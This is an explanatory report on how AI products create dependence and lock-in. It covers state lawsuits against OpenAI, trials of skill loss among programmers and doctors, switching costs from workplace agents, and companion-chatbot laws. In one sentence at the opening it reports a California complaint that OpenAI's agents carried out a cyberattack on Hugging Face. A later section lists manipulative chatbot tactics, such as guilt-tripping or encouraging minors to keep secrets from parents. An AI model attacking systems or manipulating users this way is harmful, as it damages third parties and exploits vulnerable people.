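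Two more states sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Oregon's case is about children and seeks $2.035 billion. In the state's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, Duncan (2026) says that ChatGPT's human-like design hooks children into emotional dependence. The legal claim is again that OpenAI misrepresented the product as safe. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that no specific incident in Oregon prompted the case. The state also says that the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, a version OpenAI introduced in August 2026, are easy to get around.

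OpenAI did not immediately comment on the Texas or Oregon suits. Its fullest reply to the October cases appears in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company said it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and would keep adding to them. It said it wanted rules for the whole industry, not just one company. In response to an earlier investigation by a group of states, it said it had "disallowed advertising that targets kids", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Break reminders address how long a session lasts, but they do little about a model whose manner brings people back the next day.

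The states could win without proving anything about dependence, because a court could find that OpenAI misled parents about safety regardless of why ChatGPT flattered users. New York, which leads the investigation with California, has subpoenaed documents on OpenAI's advertising and on user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. Those documents may reveal more about the incentive than a court win would, because they could show how much weight OpenAI gave to return visits when it chose which version of a model to release.

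## Skill loss among programmers and doctors who use AI

Losing a skill makes people dependent on AI in general more than on one company's product. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided would be about as well off with Claude as with ChatGPT, but much worse off with neither. Someone who switches between them may lose part of their history, and although an export tool can help with that, it can't restore their skills.

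In an invented example, a programmer's work is worth $60 a month to her with AI and $40 without it, so she would pay up to $20 for an assistant. After a year without practice, her unaided work is worth $25, and she would pay up to $35. A company with no rivals could raise its price by $15. If several equally good rivals each sell at their own cost of $10, she still pays $10 and no seller earns more from her. Sellers gain from lost skill when competition is weak, or when the loss keeps a profitable customer from giving up AI.

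A company with a large market share gains more from making customers dependent on AI. Suppose a customer who cannot do without AI is worth an extra $50 a year to whichever company serves her. If customers move between companies in proportion to market share, a company with 60% of the market can expect $30 of that, and one with 5% only $2.50. The economist Gary Becker argued similarly in 1962 that employers have little reason to pay for general training because workers can take the skill elsewhere, as Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) explain in *Managing the Human Fallback*. Likewise, a small AI company that makes people reliant on AI mostly creates customers for its rivals. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI companies.

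### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a set of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. One group had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

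The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is a difference of about 15% of the total, although the paper reports 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, and four people without it ran out of time.

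Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant.

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
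| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had it do everything, and they scored far higher. But the groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been more curious and would have learned more anyway.

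Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had nothing obvious to gain from this result. In its account of the trial, Anthropic says people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work.

The trial measured how well people learned something new, using a quiz given immediately afterwards, so it does not show that experienced programmers forget what they already know.

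### Other trials of learning with AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. Two of them used fraction problems. In the better-controlled of these, one group could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 problems and then lost access without warning. They solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had AI. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so their way of using it may not have caused this difference. Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so missed practice and less willingness to make an effort are more likely explanations for the lower scores.

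AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

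### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others.

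In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors may also have been more rushed in the later period. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, an omission that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, says could matter a great deal. The largest fall was at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, and an unusually high rate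 tends to drop back by itself.

When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This is lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Since AI usually raises detection, the patients or working conditions may have changed too, which is another reason for caution. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so the study does not show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

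*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study.

### A larger Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

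| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between doctors. The trial was larger than the Polish study and was planned in advance, but the researchers did not randomise the order of the phases. Its results also do not rule out a fall to about 23% among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

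Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case, a hospital that gave up AI would go through a period of worse work, which could harm patients but would not keep the hospital dependent on AI for long.

### A model of forgetting and relearning

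Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models how such a period could keep a whole population using AI. People work either with AI or without it and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Skill runs from 0 to 1, grows with unaided practice and fades with AI use. In the simplest version,

change in the share using AI = k × x × (1 − x) × (b − m)

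where x is the share of people using AI, b is what AI-assisted work is worth, m is the average skill of people still working without it, and k is how strongly and quickly people copy each other. An expert's unaided work is worth 1. AI use spreads when b is greater than m.

Among experts m is 1, so AI spreads only if b is above 1. How fast skills fade doesn't affect this threshold, because nobody has lost any skill yet. Going back is harder because, once everyone relies on AI, a person who stops using it has almost no skill and may give up before relearning enough for others to follow. With Lambiotte's main settings, the population goes back only if b falls below 0.32, whereas without skill loss it would go back as soon as b fell below 1. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for going back from 0.32 to 0.49, but changing the speed of forgetting doesn't affect it.

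A temporary bargain can therefore have lasting effects. Lambiotte ran simulations where people also sometimes switched at random, raising b from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while and then lowering it again. If people reconsider their choice about once a week, the population never stayed reliant on AI after a 15-week bargain but always did after a 17-week one. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a related model, where AI use jumped once b reached 0.925 and fell back only when b dropped to 0.325.

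An individual's cost of switching away from AI grows with use. Suppose an expert's unaided work is worth $1,000 a week, and she adopts an AI that makes her work worth $1,200 a week after she pays for it. The AI's price then rises until her assisted work is worth only $600 a week after that payment. The table uses Lambiotte's main rates, at which skills take about five weeks to adapt.

| Weeks she has relied on AI | Weekly value of her unaided work | Weeks of practice to get back to $600 | Income lost meanwhile |
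|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | $0 |
| 5 | $368 | 2.3 | $245 |
| 10 | $135 | 3.9 | $780 |
| 20 | $18 | 4.5 | $1,110 |

A person in the model who quits AI after ten weeks of use would be better off overall about nine weeks later. People in the model don't foresee this because they compare only what they and others earn today. Some of the lock-in therefore comes from short-sightedness, and a loan or paid retraining could help people through the difficult weeks after quitting.

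Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, and skills fade very quickly in it. Someone who used AI all the time would lose about nine-tenths of their skill in 12 weeks. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by only about a fifth in three months, and AI may not have caused all of that fall, though the doctors also worked without AI on some days. The model also leaves out competition between AI companies, so it cannot show whether a company with competitors could raise prices in this way.

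### When people are right to stop practising

Most people who own a calculator have stopped practising long division, and few regret it. A skill that a tool has replaced may not be worth the time it takes to practise. If a programmer's AI is unavailable five days a year and her unaided work is worth $300 a day, keeping her skill is worth $1,500 a year. If practice costs her $2,600 a year in lost time, she should let the skill go. If the AI is unavailable 20 days a year, the skill is worth $6,000 and she should keep it.

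This argument holds when the tool is reliably available, competition keeps its price down and nobody needs to check its output. Singh and colleagues distinguish how good an AI is when it works from how often it works. If an AI gets better but fails just as often, a human has to fill in for it just as often. Competition matters because people who have lost the skill cannot do the work themselves if prices rise across the market.

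The most serious problem for programmers is the need to check the AI's work. Singh and colleagues report that AI writes about three-quarters of new code at Google and that engineers approve it. An engineer who cannot find errors adds little by approving code, and Shen and Tamkin's AI group did worst at finding errors. The objection will become stronger for programming if AI also gets better than engineers at checking code. It is weaker for colonoscopy, because the doctor still steers the camera and the AI can mark only what the camera shows. Much of the harm from a doctor's lost skill also falls on patients, who did not choose the tool.

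### Products that keep people in practice

An assistant can give hints before answers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help left high-school students worse at mathematics when they worked without it. In the same trial, a tutor designed to guide students largely removed the harm. A product can also ask for the user's judgment before showing the AI's. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that coding agents should help developers keep learning as the agents take over more of the work.

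AI companies have some economic incentive to reduce over-reliance, although *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) says there is no apparent one, especially for encouraging people to use AI less. Schools want students to learn, and employers may want staff who can take over when AI fails. Singh and colleagues add that workers prefer jobs that build skill, which gives employers another reason to want AI tools that do so. An AI company that charges a flat subscription also saves money when a customer needs fewer answers.

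Small companies have more reason than large ones to offer a teaching mode. Suppose the mode would earn a company $5 a year per user by attracting people who want to learn, but would prevent the reliance worth $50 a year in the earlier example. The company with 60% of the market would give up $30 to gain $5, while the one with 5% would give up only $2.50.

Users may not choose to practise, though. In Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment, 61% of people with AI mainly asked it for answers. Employers can require practice, for example by setting a minimum number of cases to handle without AI. But the Polish centres already had days without AI, and detection fell on those days. A hospital that relies on such days would also need to track its doctors' performance on them.

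## AI agents that hold a customer's workflows and permissions

A company whose staff can no longer work without AI can still choose its supplier, but switching becomes harder once one supplier's agent holds the company's logins and information about how its teams work, and runs its weekly tasks. In 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an agent of this kind for workplaces, and OpenAI launched one for individuals, which it calls a dot.

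### Why AI companies want to sell more than a model

The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that selling access to AI models may be a poor business. They start from a textbook result called the Bertrand paradox. If two companies sell the same product and each can make it for $2, neither can charge $3 for long, because the other would take its customers by charging $2.90. The price falls to $2, which leaves nothing to pay back the original investment.

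They think AI models come unusually close to this case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar costs and sell models of similar quality, which customers can compare on hundreds of public benchmarks. Each can serve customers almost anywhere and change its prices at will. Switching takes little work because routing tools let a customer's software send requests to any company's model.

Higher sales would not solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that investment in AI infrastructure will reach $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. At a net margin of 5%, companies would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue to earn that back in five years. The upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP.

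They also looked at six older industries with heavy upfront costs, including railways, telecoms and airlines. The companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. In the late 1990s, telecoms capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because it is hard to replace. Cloud computing also needs expensive infrastructure, but providers escaped low margins through exit charges, spending commitments and services that work only on one company's cloud.

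Narayanan and Kapur conclude that AI companies will try to become more like software companies. AI companies can sell finished products instead of raw model access, then systems built into a customer's business, and eventually "digital workers". OpenAI already sells businesses Presence, an agent that follows the customer's policies and has access to the customer's systems to do a specific job, such as resolving billing problems.

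Narayanan and Kapur base their argument on theory and historical comparison, and they do not measure anyone's switching costs. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes the low profits of railways and telecoms to regulation. If he is right, the history is weaker evidence about AI. Prices also have not yet fallen as the theory predicts. On OpenRouter in 2025, closed models cost about eight times as much as open ones and still handled most of the traffic, although switching there takes almost no effort. Narayanan and Kapur would attribute this to a transitional period in which new models keep getting better. But if customers keep paying extra for the best model, AI companies will have less need to lock them in.

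They also doubt that some of the barriers will last. Large customers have professional buyers who will insist on a way out before they sign, and regulators can easily spot a contract that ties customers in. OpenAI's store for custom versions of ChatGPT did not become a lasting marketplace, and Claude's plugins are too thin to keep anyone from leaving. Much of the data that would make an agent hard to replace sits in older systems such as Salesforce and SAP, where AI companies cannot easily reach it.

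### What an agent accumulates

Claude Tag, which works inside the workplace messaging service Slack, launched on 23 June, according to Fortune's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (2026). An employee asks for something in a channel, and the agent breaks the job into steps, completes them and posts the result for the team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Tag, a more capable AI teammate* (2026).

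Claude Tag has its own identity in Slack instead of borrowing the permissions of whoever gave it the task. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that several people may direct the agent at once, so no single person's permissions would always be right. Administrators therefore decide what it may do. An agent can also plan its work ahead and react to new developments when the person who made the request is offline. This helps the customer because work can continue after the employee who set it up resigns. This arrangement also puts many teams' routines in one place, so cancelling the service would interrupt all of them.

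The agent keeps separate context for each channel and workspace. In Anthropic's example, a legal team's channel has its own tools and memory, separate from those of the engineers.

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026 for subscribers to its more expensive plans. On 2 December it extended them to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. A dot runs on its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Over time it learns the user's preferences, way of thinking and expected standard of work, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). It can also draw on ChatGPT's existing memory from the start, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

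| What the agent holds | What the customer gains | What moving to a rival takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored context | Less explaining | Copying it out and checking it |
| Connected accounts | Work across email, files and calendars | Connecting each account again |
| Permissions | Fewer requests for approval | Deciding again what the agent may do alone |
| Custom instructions | Work in the preferred style | Copying them, then adjusting them to a new model |
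| Automated routines | Tasks that run by themselves | Rebuilding and testing each one |
| Colleagues' habits | A shared way of working | Retraining people |

Most of what an agent holds for a customer grows with use, but at different rates. A user can connect ten apps in an afternoon and then add none for a year. Routines accumulate more steadily, and users may forget why they set up many of them. Permissions may be the most valuable, because they rest on trust. Someone who has watched an agent handle her email for six months may let it reply without asking, but she would probably not give a new agent that freedom on its first day.

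In August 2026 OpenAI introduced Computer History, an optional feature that can add to the stored context by recording what someone does in selected apps and websites on Mac. According to *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, OpenAI's release notes for business customers, an administrator must enable the feature before employees can opt in, and employees can inspect and delete what it records. Dots, by contrast, have been available to eligible Enterprise customers since 18 November unless an administrator opts out. The search experiment suggests that many organisations will leave that setting alone, although IT departments probably pay more attention to settings than people using a browser at home do.

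Narayanan and Kapur warn that an agent embedded in every team could become a digital employee that "effectively cannot be fired". Companies also lose undocumented knowledge when an experienced human employee leaves, and they usually cope. But employees leave one at a time and can often train a successor, whereas an agent that serves every team would leave all of them at once. A supplier could reduce the problem by having its agent write a handover document that lists every routine, its purpose and the accounts it uses.

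### What happens when a customer leaves

A company that stops using Claude Tag can at least see what it has to replace. Administrators can view, edit and delete the agent's memory, and an audit page lists every scheduled and one-off task across the organisation. They could copy the memory into another product and recreate the tasks there from the list.

ChatGPT users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and in some university workspaces, can download their data, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The download is a ZIP file with a viewer for searching old conversations, and it can take up to seven days to arrive. It is a useful record of past conversations, but not a working agent.

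Dots come only with paid plans. Engadget's *How to cancel your ChatGPT subscription (and why you might want to)* explains that after a user cancels, the paid features last until the end of the current billing period. If the user deletes the account, OpenAI removes most of its data within 30 days, and nobody can recover a deleted chat. A user who wants the archive should therefore request it at least a week before deleting the account, and copy any unfinished work off the dot's computer.

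An export file cannot transfer an agent's permissions. When a user connects Gmail to ChatGPT, Google gives access only to OpenAI, so a rival has to request its own. This is good for security, because otherwise anyone who stole the export could read the user's email. It also means that the EU's Data Act, where it applies, can make a supplier hand over data but not a working set-up. Unless users who leave disconnect their old agent, it may keep access it no longer needs.

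### Discounts and awards for volume

AI companies can also make leaving expensive through their contracts. Narayanan and Kapur mention multi-year agreements, discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount, and prepaid credits. They say AI companies already use some of these, though the terms are rarely public.

A discount on total spending can make it unprofitable to move even a small part of the work to another supplier. In an invented example, a company buys AI services with a list price of $1 million a year. Its supplier takes 15% off the whole bill, but only if the company buys at least $1 million worth at list price. A rival offers to do any part of the work for 30% below list price.

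| Share of the work moved to the rival | Paid to the first supplier | Paid to the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $850,000 | $0 | $850,000 |
| 10% | $900,000 | $70,000 | $970,000 |
| 30% | $700,000 | $210,000 | $910,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $350,000 | $850,000 |
| All | $0 | $700,000 | $700,000 |

The rival is cheaper for every task, yet the company would lose $120,000 by giving it a tenth of the work. In general,

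most the rival can charge = (share of work moved − discount) × total list price

For a tenth of the work, the figure is (10% − 15%) × $1 million, or −$50,000, so the rival would have to pay the company $50,000 to take the work.

The company would save $150,000 by moving everything, but an agent may make that impractical. If 60% of the work runs through routines that would take a year to rebuild, the company can move at most 40% now, and its total cost would rise to $880,000. The company therefore has a reason to leave even the movable work with the supplier. Airline status tiers have a similar effect because they too reward customers for reaching a total within a year.

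A 15% discount on every dollar, with no threshold, would not have this effect, because moving a tenth of the work would cut the total from $850,000 to $835,000. Commitments and prepaid credits are stricter than the threshold in one respect. A company that has already paid $850,000 for the year saves nothing by using less, so a rival can win work only by doing it better. Such contracts also have legitimate uses, since a supplier that knows its sales in advance can reserve the right amount of computing power and pass on the saving.

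OpenAI's published offers to smaller customers are milder. Its *ChatGPT release notes* describe a $500-a-month Pro plan, introduced in September 2026, that has the largest allowance of the Pro plans and is the only one with access to a faster version of the company's best model. In October the company doubled the allowance for coding and other work on two of its three Pro plans. It also gives eligible Pro and Business subscribers free credits for building software on its models, and gives approved university labs in the life sciences up to 30 free seats for up to a year. Cloud companies have long given start-ups similar credits. A start-up that builds its product on free credits may find it costly to switch providers by the time the credits run out.

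Agents have come with introductory offers too. For the first month after the launch, using a dot did not count towards eligible subscribers' allowances. Earlier in the year, OpenAI offered its shared workplace agents free and planned to charge for them from May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. Both offers fit the bargain-then-ripoff pattern, but a seller could also make them just to get people to try something new. Seeing what customers are charged after they have built dozens of routines would help show which explanation is right.

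At its developer conference in 2025, OpenAI gave plaques to customers who had used 10 billion, 100 billion or a trillion tokens. Customers keep the plaque if they leave, so it doesn't make switching providers harder, but it rewards them for usage rather than results.

Token leaderboards, which rank employees by how much AI they use, are a stranger case because the customer runs them. Narayanan and Kapur call them irrational and wasteful. Suppose two programmers fix the same bug, one with 2 million tokens and the other with 20 million. At $3 per million tokens, the first fix costs $6 and the second $60, yet the second programmer ranks higher. The employee gains status while the employer pays, as with airline points earned on business trips. An employer may reasonably want reluctant staff to try AI, but could count finished work instead.

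### Agents that help people switch

Agents may also make markets more competitive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argued that they can do the work of migration. OpenAI advertises a similar use in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, where a dot notices that an internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal. In another example, it finds that a television the user bought recently is now $300 cheaper and prepares a refund request for the user to approve. An agent that checks prices every month would get around the inattention that keeps many people with a search engine they don't prefer, and the procrastination that keeps them on an expensive contract.

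Agents would remove some switching costs more easily than others. The table compares how an invented company with 200 employees would replace its workplace agent by hand and with the new agent's help.

| Task | Hours by hand | Hours with the new agent's help |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and checking stored context | 80 | 20 |
| Reviewing and reconnecting 30 apps | 240 | 200 |
| Rebuilding and testing 60 routines | 240 | 60 |
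| Retraining 200 employees | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 960 | 680 |

At $60 an hour, the cost falls from $57,600 to $40,800. If the rival saves the company $2,400 a month, the move pays for itself in 17 months instead of 24. In this example, most of the remaining cost comes from security reviews and people's habits, which an agent can do little about. A company with hundreds of routines and few employees would gain far more.

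The seller's revenue also affects how hard an agent looks for savings. A subscription gives OpenAI some reason to make dots good at cutting bills, because users who save money will renew. Meta's agent Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it with a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). If that cut were 2%, Meta would earn $2 a month if Muse signed a user up for a $100 internet plan and $1.20 for a $60 one. No seller has much reason to build an agent that recommends its own replacement. Outsiders could test this by asking several agents to find the cheapest adequate AI subscription and checking whether each favours its own maker's product.

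Open protocols may keep suppliers replaceable. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI models to tools and data. If a company builds an MCP connection to its stock database, any agent that supports the standard can use it. Narayanan and Kapur accept that much of the value could go to customers and to the firms that install agents for them if such standards keep the software that coordinates agents simple and easy to swap.

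OpenAI's Agents API, a developer service released in a test version in September 2026, lets customers connect their own tools through MCP and run agents on their own computers. But OpenAI manages the sessions that keep an agent's place in a long job, and condenses the context when it grows too long. A customer could switch suppliers fairly easily between jobs but would have more trouble in the middle of one. Routing tools have the same limit, because they can send the next request to a different model but do not transfer what the last agent learned.

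### How businesses move between models

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025. Over the previous year, 11% had switched model supplier, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. Yet Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of businesses' model use had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%.

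Both can be true in a growing market. A company that spent $100 with OpenAI last year might spend $100 there again this year and $200 with Anthropic. It has not switched, but OpenAI's share of its spending has dropped from 100% to 33%. Menlo's figures are consistent with businesses keeping existing work with their current supplier and choosing freely for new work. That freedom keeps suppliers competing, and a discount on total spending would take it away.

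The 11% figure does not show that the other companies were locked in. Many may have stayed because their supplier's next model was good enough. The survey is also too old to cover Claude Tag or dots, and it was mostly about companies that build software on models, for whom Narayanan and Kapur expect switching to be easy.

A better test would compare customers who buy only model access with similar customers who use the same supplier's agents, after a rival releases a clearly better or cheaper model. If the first group moves some of their work to the rival within a few months and the second group does not, the agents are probably keeping the second group from switching. AI companies and routing services have the data to check this, but none appears to have published it.

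### Whether outside agents may use a platform

An agent can compare offers or move data only where website owners allow it. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon said the agent entered its store without permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should be able to do whatever the customer can. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon for the time being, finding that the customer's permission was probably not enough without Amazon's. An appeals court then put the judge's order on hold.

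Amazon has a real security concern, because a malicious web page can trick an agent with access to a customer's account. It also has a commercial interest in keeping outside agents away, since it earns money from advertisements that an agent would ignore and offers its own shopping assistant. If platforms can turn away any agent they dislike, agents will mainly help people switch between companies that don't mind losing customers. A rule could let platforms require agents to identify themselves and behave safely, but not let them refuse agents that comply. This would address the security concern with less harm to competition.

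In May 2025 Slack, whose owner Salesforce sells its own AI agents, changed its terms to stop outside companies from copying customers' messages in bulk. The change protects private conversations, but it also makes it harder for a rival's agent to learn how a company works. Claude Tag relies on Slack too, so Anthropic's ability to keep those customers depends partly on access that a competitor controls.

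## Laws and company rules against rewarding chatbot use

Several US states have passed laws that limit how a chatbot may reward children for using it or pressure them to stay, but adults get much less protection. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force in September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies that offer the chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. Ten add further protections for minors.

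### The clause California dropped

California first considered restricting chatbot rewards for users of every age. The March 2025 version of Senate Bill 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. Operators would also have had to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement, usage or responses.

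The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of that version, quotes both sides. The state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill, arguing that variable rewards can lead to compulsive use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said the clause restricted speech and would have to pass strict scrutiny. Under that test, a state must show that it has a compelling reason for a restriction and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. EFF doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify a rule for all users, especially adults.

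The ban on encouraging engagement was harder to defend than the ban on random gifts. It could have applied to a chatbot language tutor that suggested another lesson the next day. A ban on random gifts restricts what a company gives people more than what its chatbot tells them.

The bill the governor signed in October 2025 no longer contained either part of the clause or the requirement for regular outside audits. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, but it does not limit rewards for any user.

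### What Nebraska's law covers

The Nebraska Legislature adopted a narrower version of the idea in *Legislative Bill 525* (2026). The governor approved it on 14 April, and it takes effect for chatbots on 1 July 2027. The law bars operators from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to encourage more engagement. To win a case, the state therefore has to prove both that the rewards were unpredictable and that the company meant to increase use.

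Suppose a companion app tells a 15-year-old that she will reach level 5 and unlock a new outfit for her character after 500 messages. The law allows this because she knows when the reward will come. It also allows the app to reward a 30-day streak with an outfit. But the app breaks the law if it gives her the outfit after a random number of messages to keep her chatting. A chatbot memory that improves with use is probably legal, because it is not much like points and does not arrive at intervals. An unusually tender reply is unpredictable, but it isn't a point either, and the company may never have planned it.

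A company could therefore comply by publishing a timetable of rewards. Levels and streaks would remain legal, although they discourage users from switching to another product and, as the café loyalty cards showed, predictable rewards can also encourage repeat use.

The law does not cover business tools, customer-service bots, voice assistants in consumer devices, services on a narrow topic, or products for developers and researchers. It also exempts a feature within an app that is not itself a conversational AI service. A character inside a social network or a game might therefore be exempt, although the same character in its own app would not be. Grok's companions would not qualify, because Grok is itself a chatbot.

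Only Nebraska's attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties start at $1,000 per violation and cannot exceed $500,000 per operator, though a court can also award damages and order the company to stop. If random gifts earned a company an extra $10 a year from each minor in the state, 5,000 minors would bring in $50,000 a year, which equals the expected cost of a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum penalty. The cap could therefore be too low to deter the company behind a popular app if enforcement is rare.

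The law also defines a minor as someone the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, is under 18. A company that never checks ages is less likely to know that a user is a minor. Colorado closes this gap by requiring operators to estimate users' ages with commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods.

### Washington's list and Colorado's draft rules

Washington's law focuses on how a chatbot talks to children. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and names eight manipulative techniques:

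- prompting a minor to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partnership
- simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when the minor wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends
- encouraging secrecy from parents
- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

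The original bill would have required operators to prohibit these techniques outright, according to an earlier text from the Washington State Legislature. The final law requires "reasonable measures" against them. Unlike Nebraska's law, it allows private lawsuits, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

De Freitas and colleagues tested several replies that this list would cover, such as "I exist solely for you" when a user said goodbye. The list less clearly covers the most effective reply they tested, a hint that the companion had one more thing to say. The hint does not appeal to guilt or loneliness, though a court might decide that it discourages breaks. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention levels or streaks.

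Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a clause on rewards almost identical to Nebraska's. It covers only rewards given at unpredictable intervals. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed rules that count login streaks, badges and leaderboards as rewards, along with features that a minor unlocks through long sessions, frequent visits or total time on the service. Healthier Colorado (2026), a group that supported the law, describes this as a ban on levels and streaks, but the draft rules do not explain how a reward for a fixed 30-day streak could be unpredictable.

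| Feature offered to a minor | Nebraska | Washington | Colorado under the August draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level or streak with a known reward | Legal | Not on the list | Counts as a reward, but may be too predictable to be illegal |
| Gift at a random moment | Illegal if the aim is more engagement | Not on the list | Illegal if the aim is more engagement |
| Memory that improves with use | Probably legal | Not on the list | Off by default |
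| Guilt when the user says goodbye | Operator must act if it makes the chatbot seem human | Operator must take reasonable measures | Operator must take reasonable measures |
| Purchase presented as necessary to the relationship | Not mentioned | Operator must take reasonable measures | Not mentioned |

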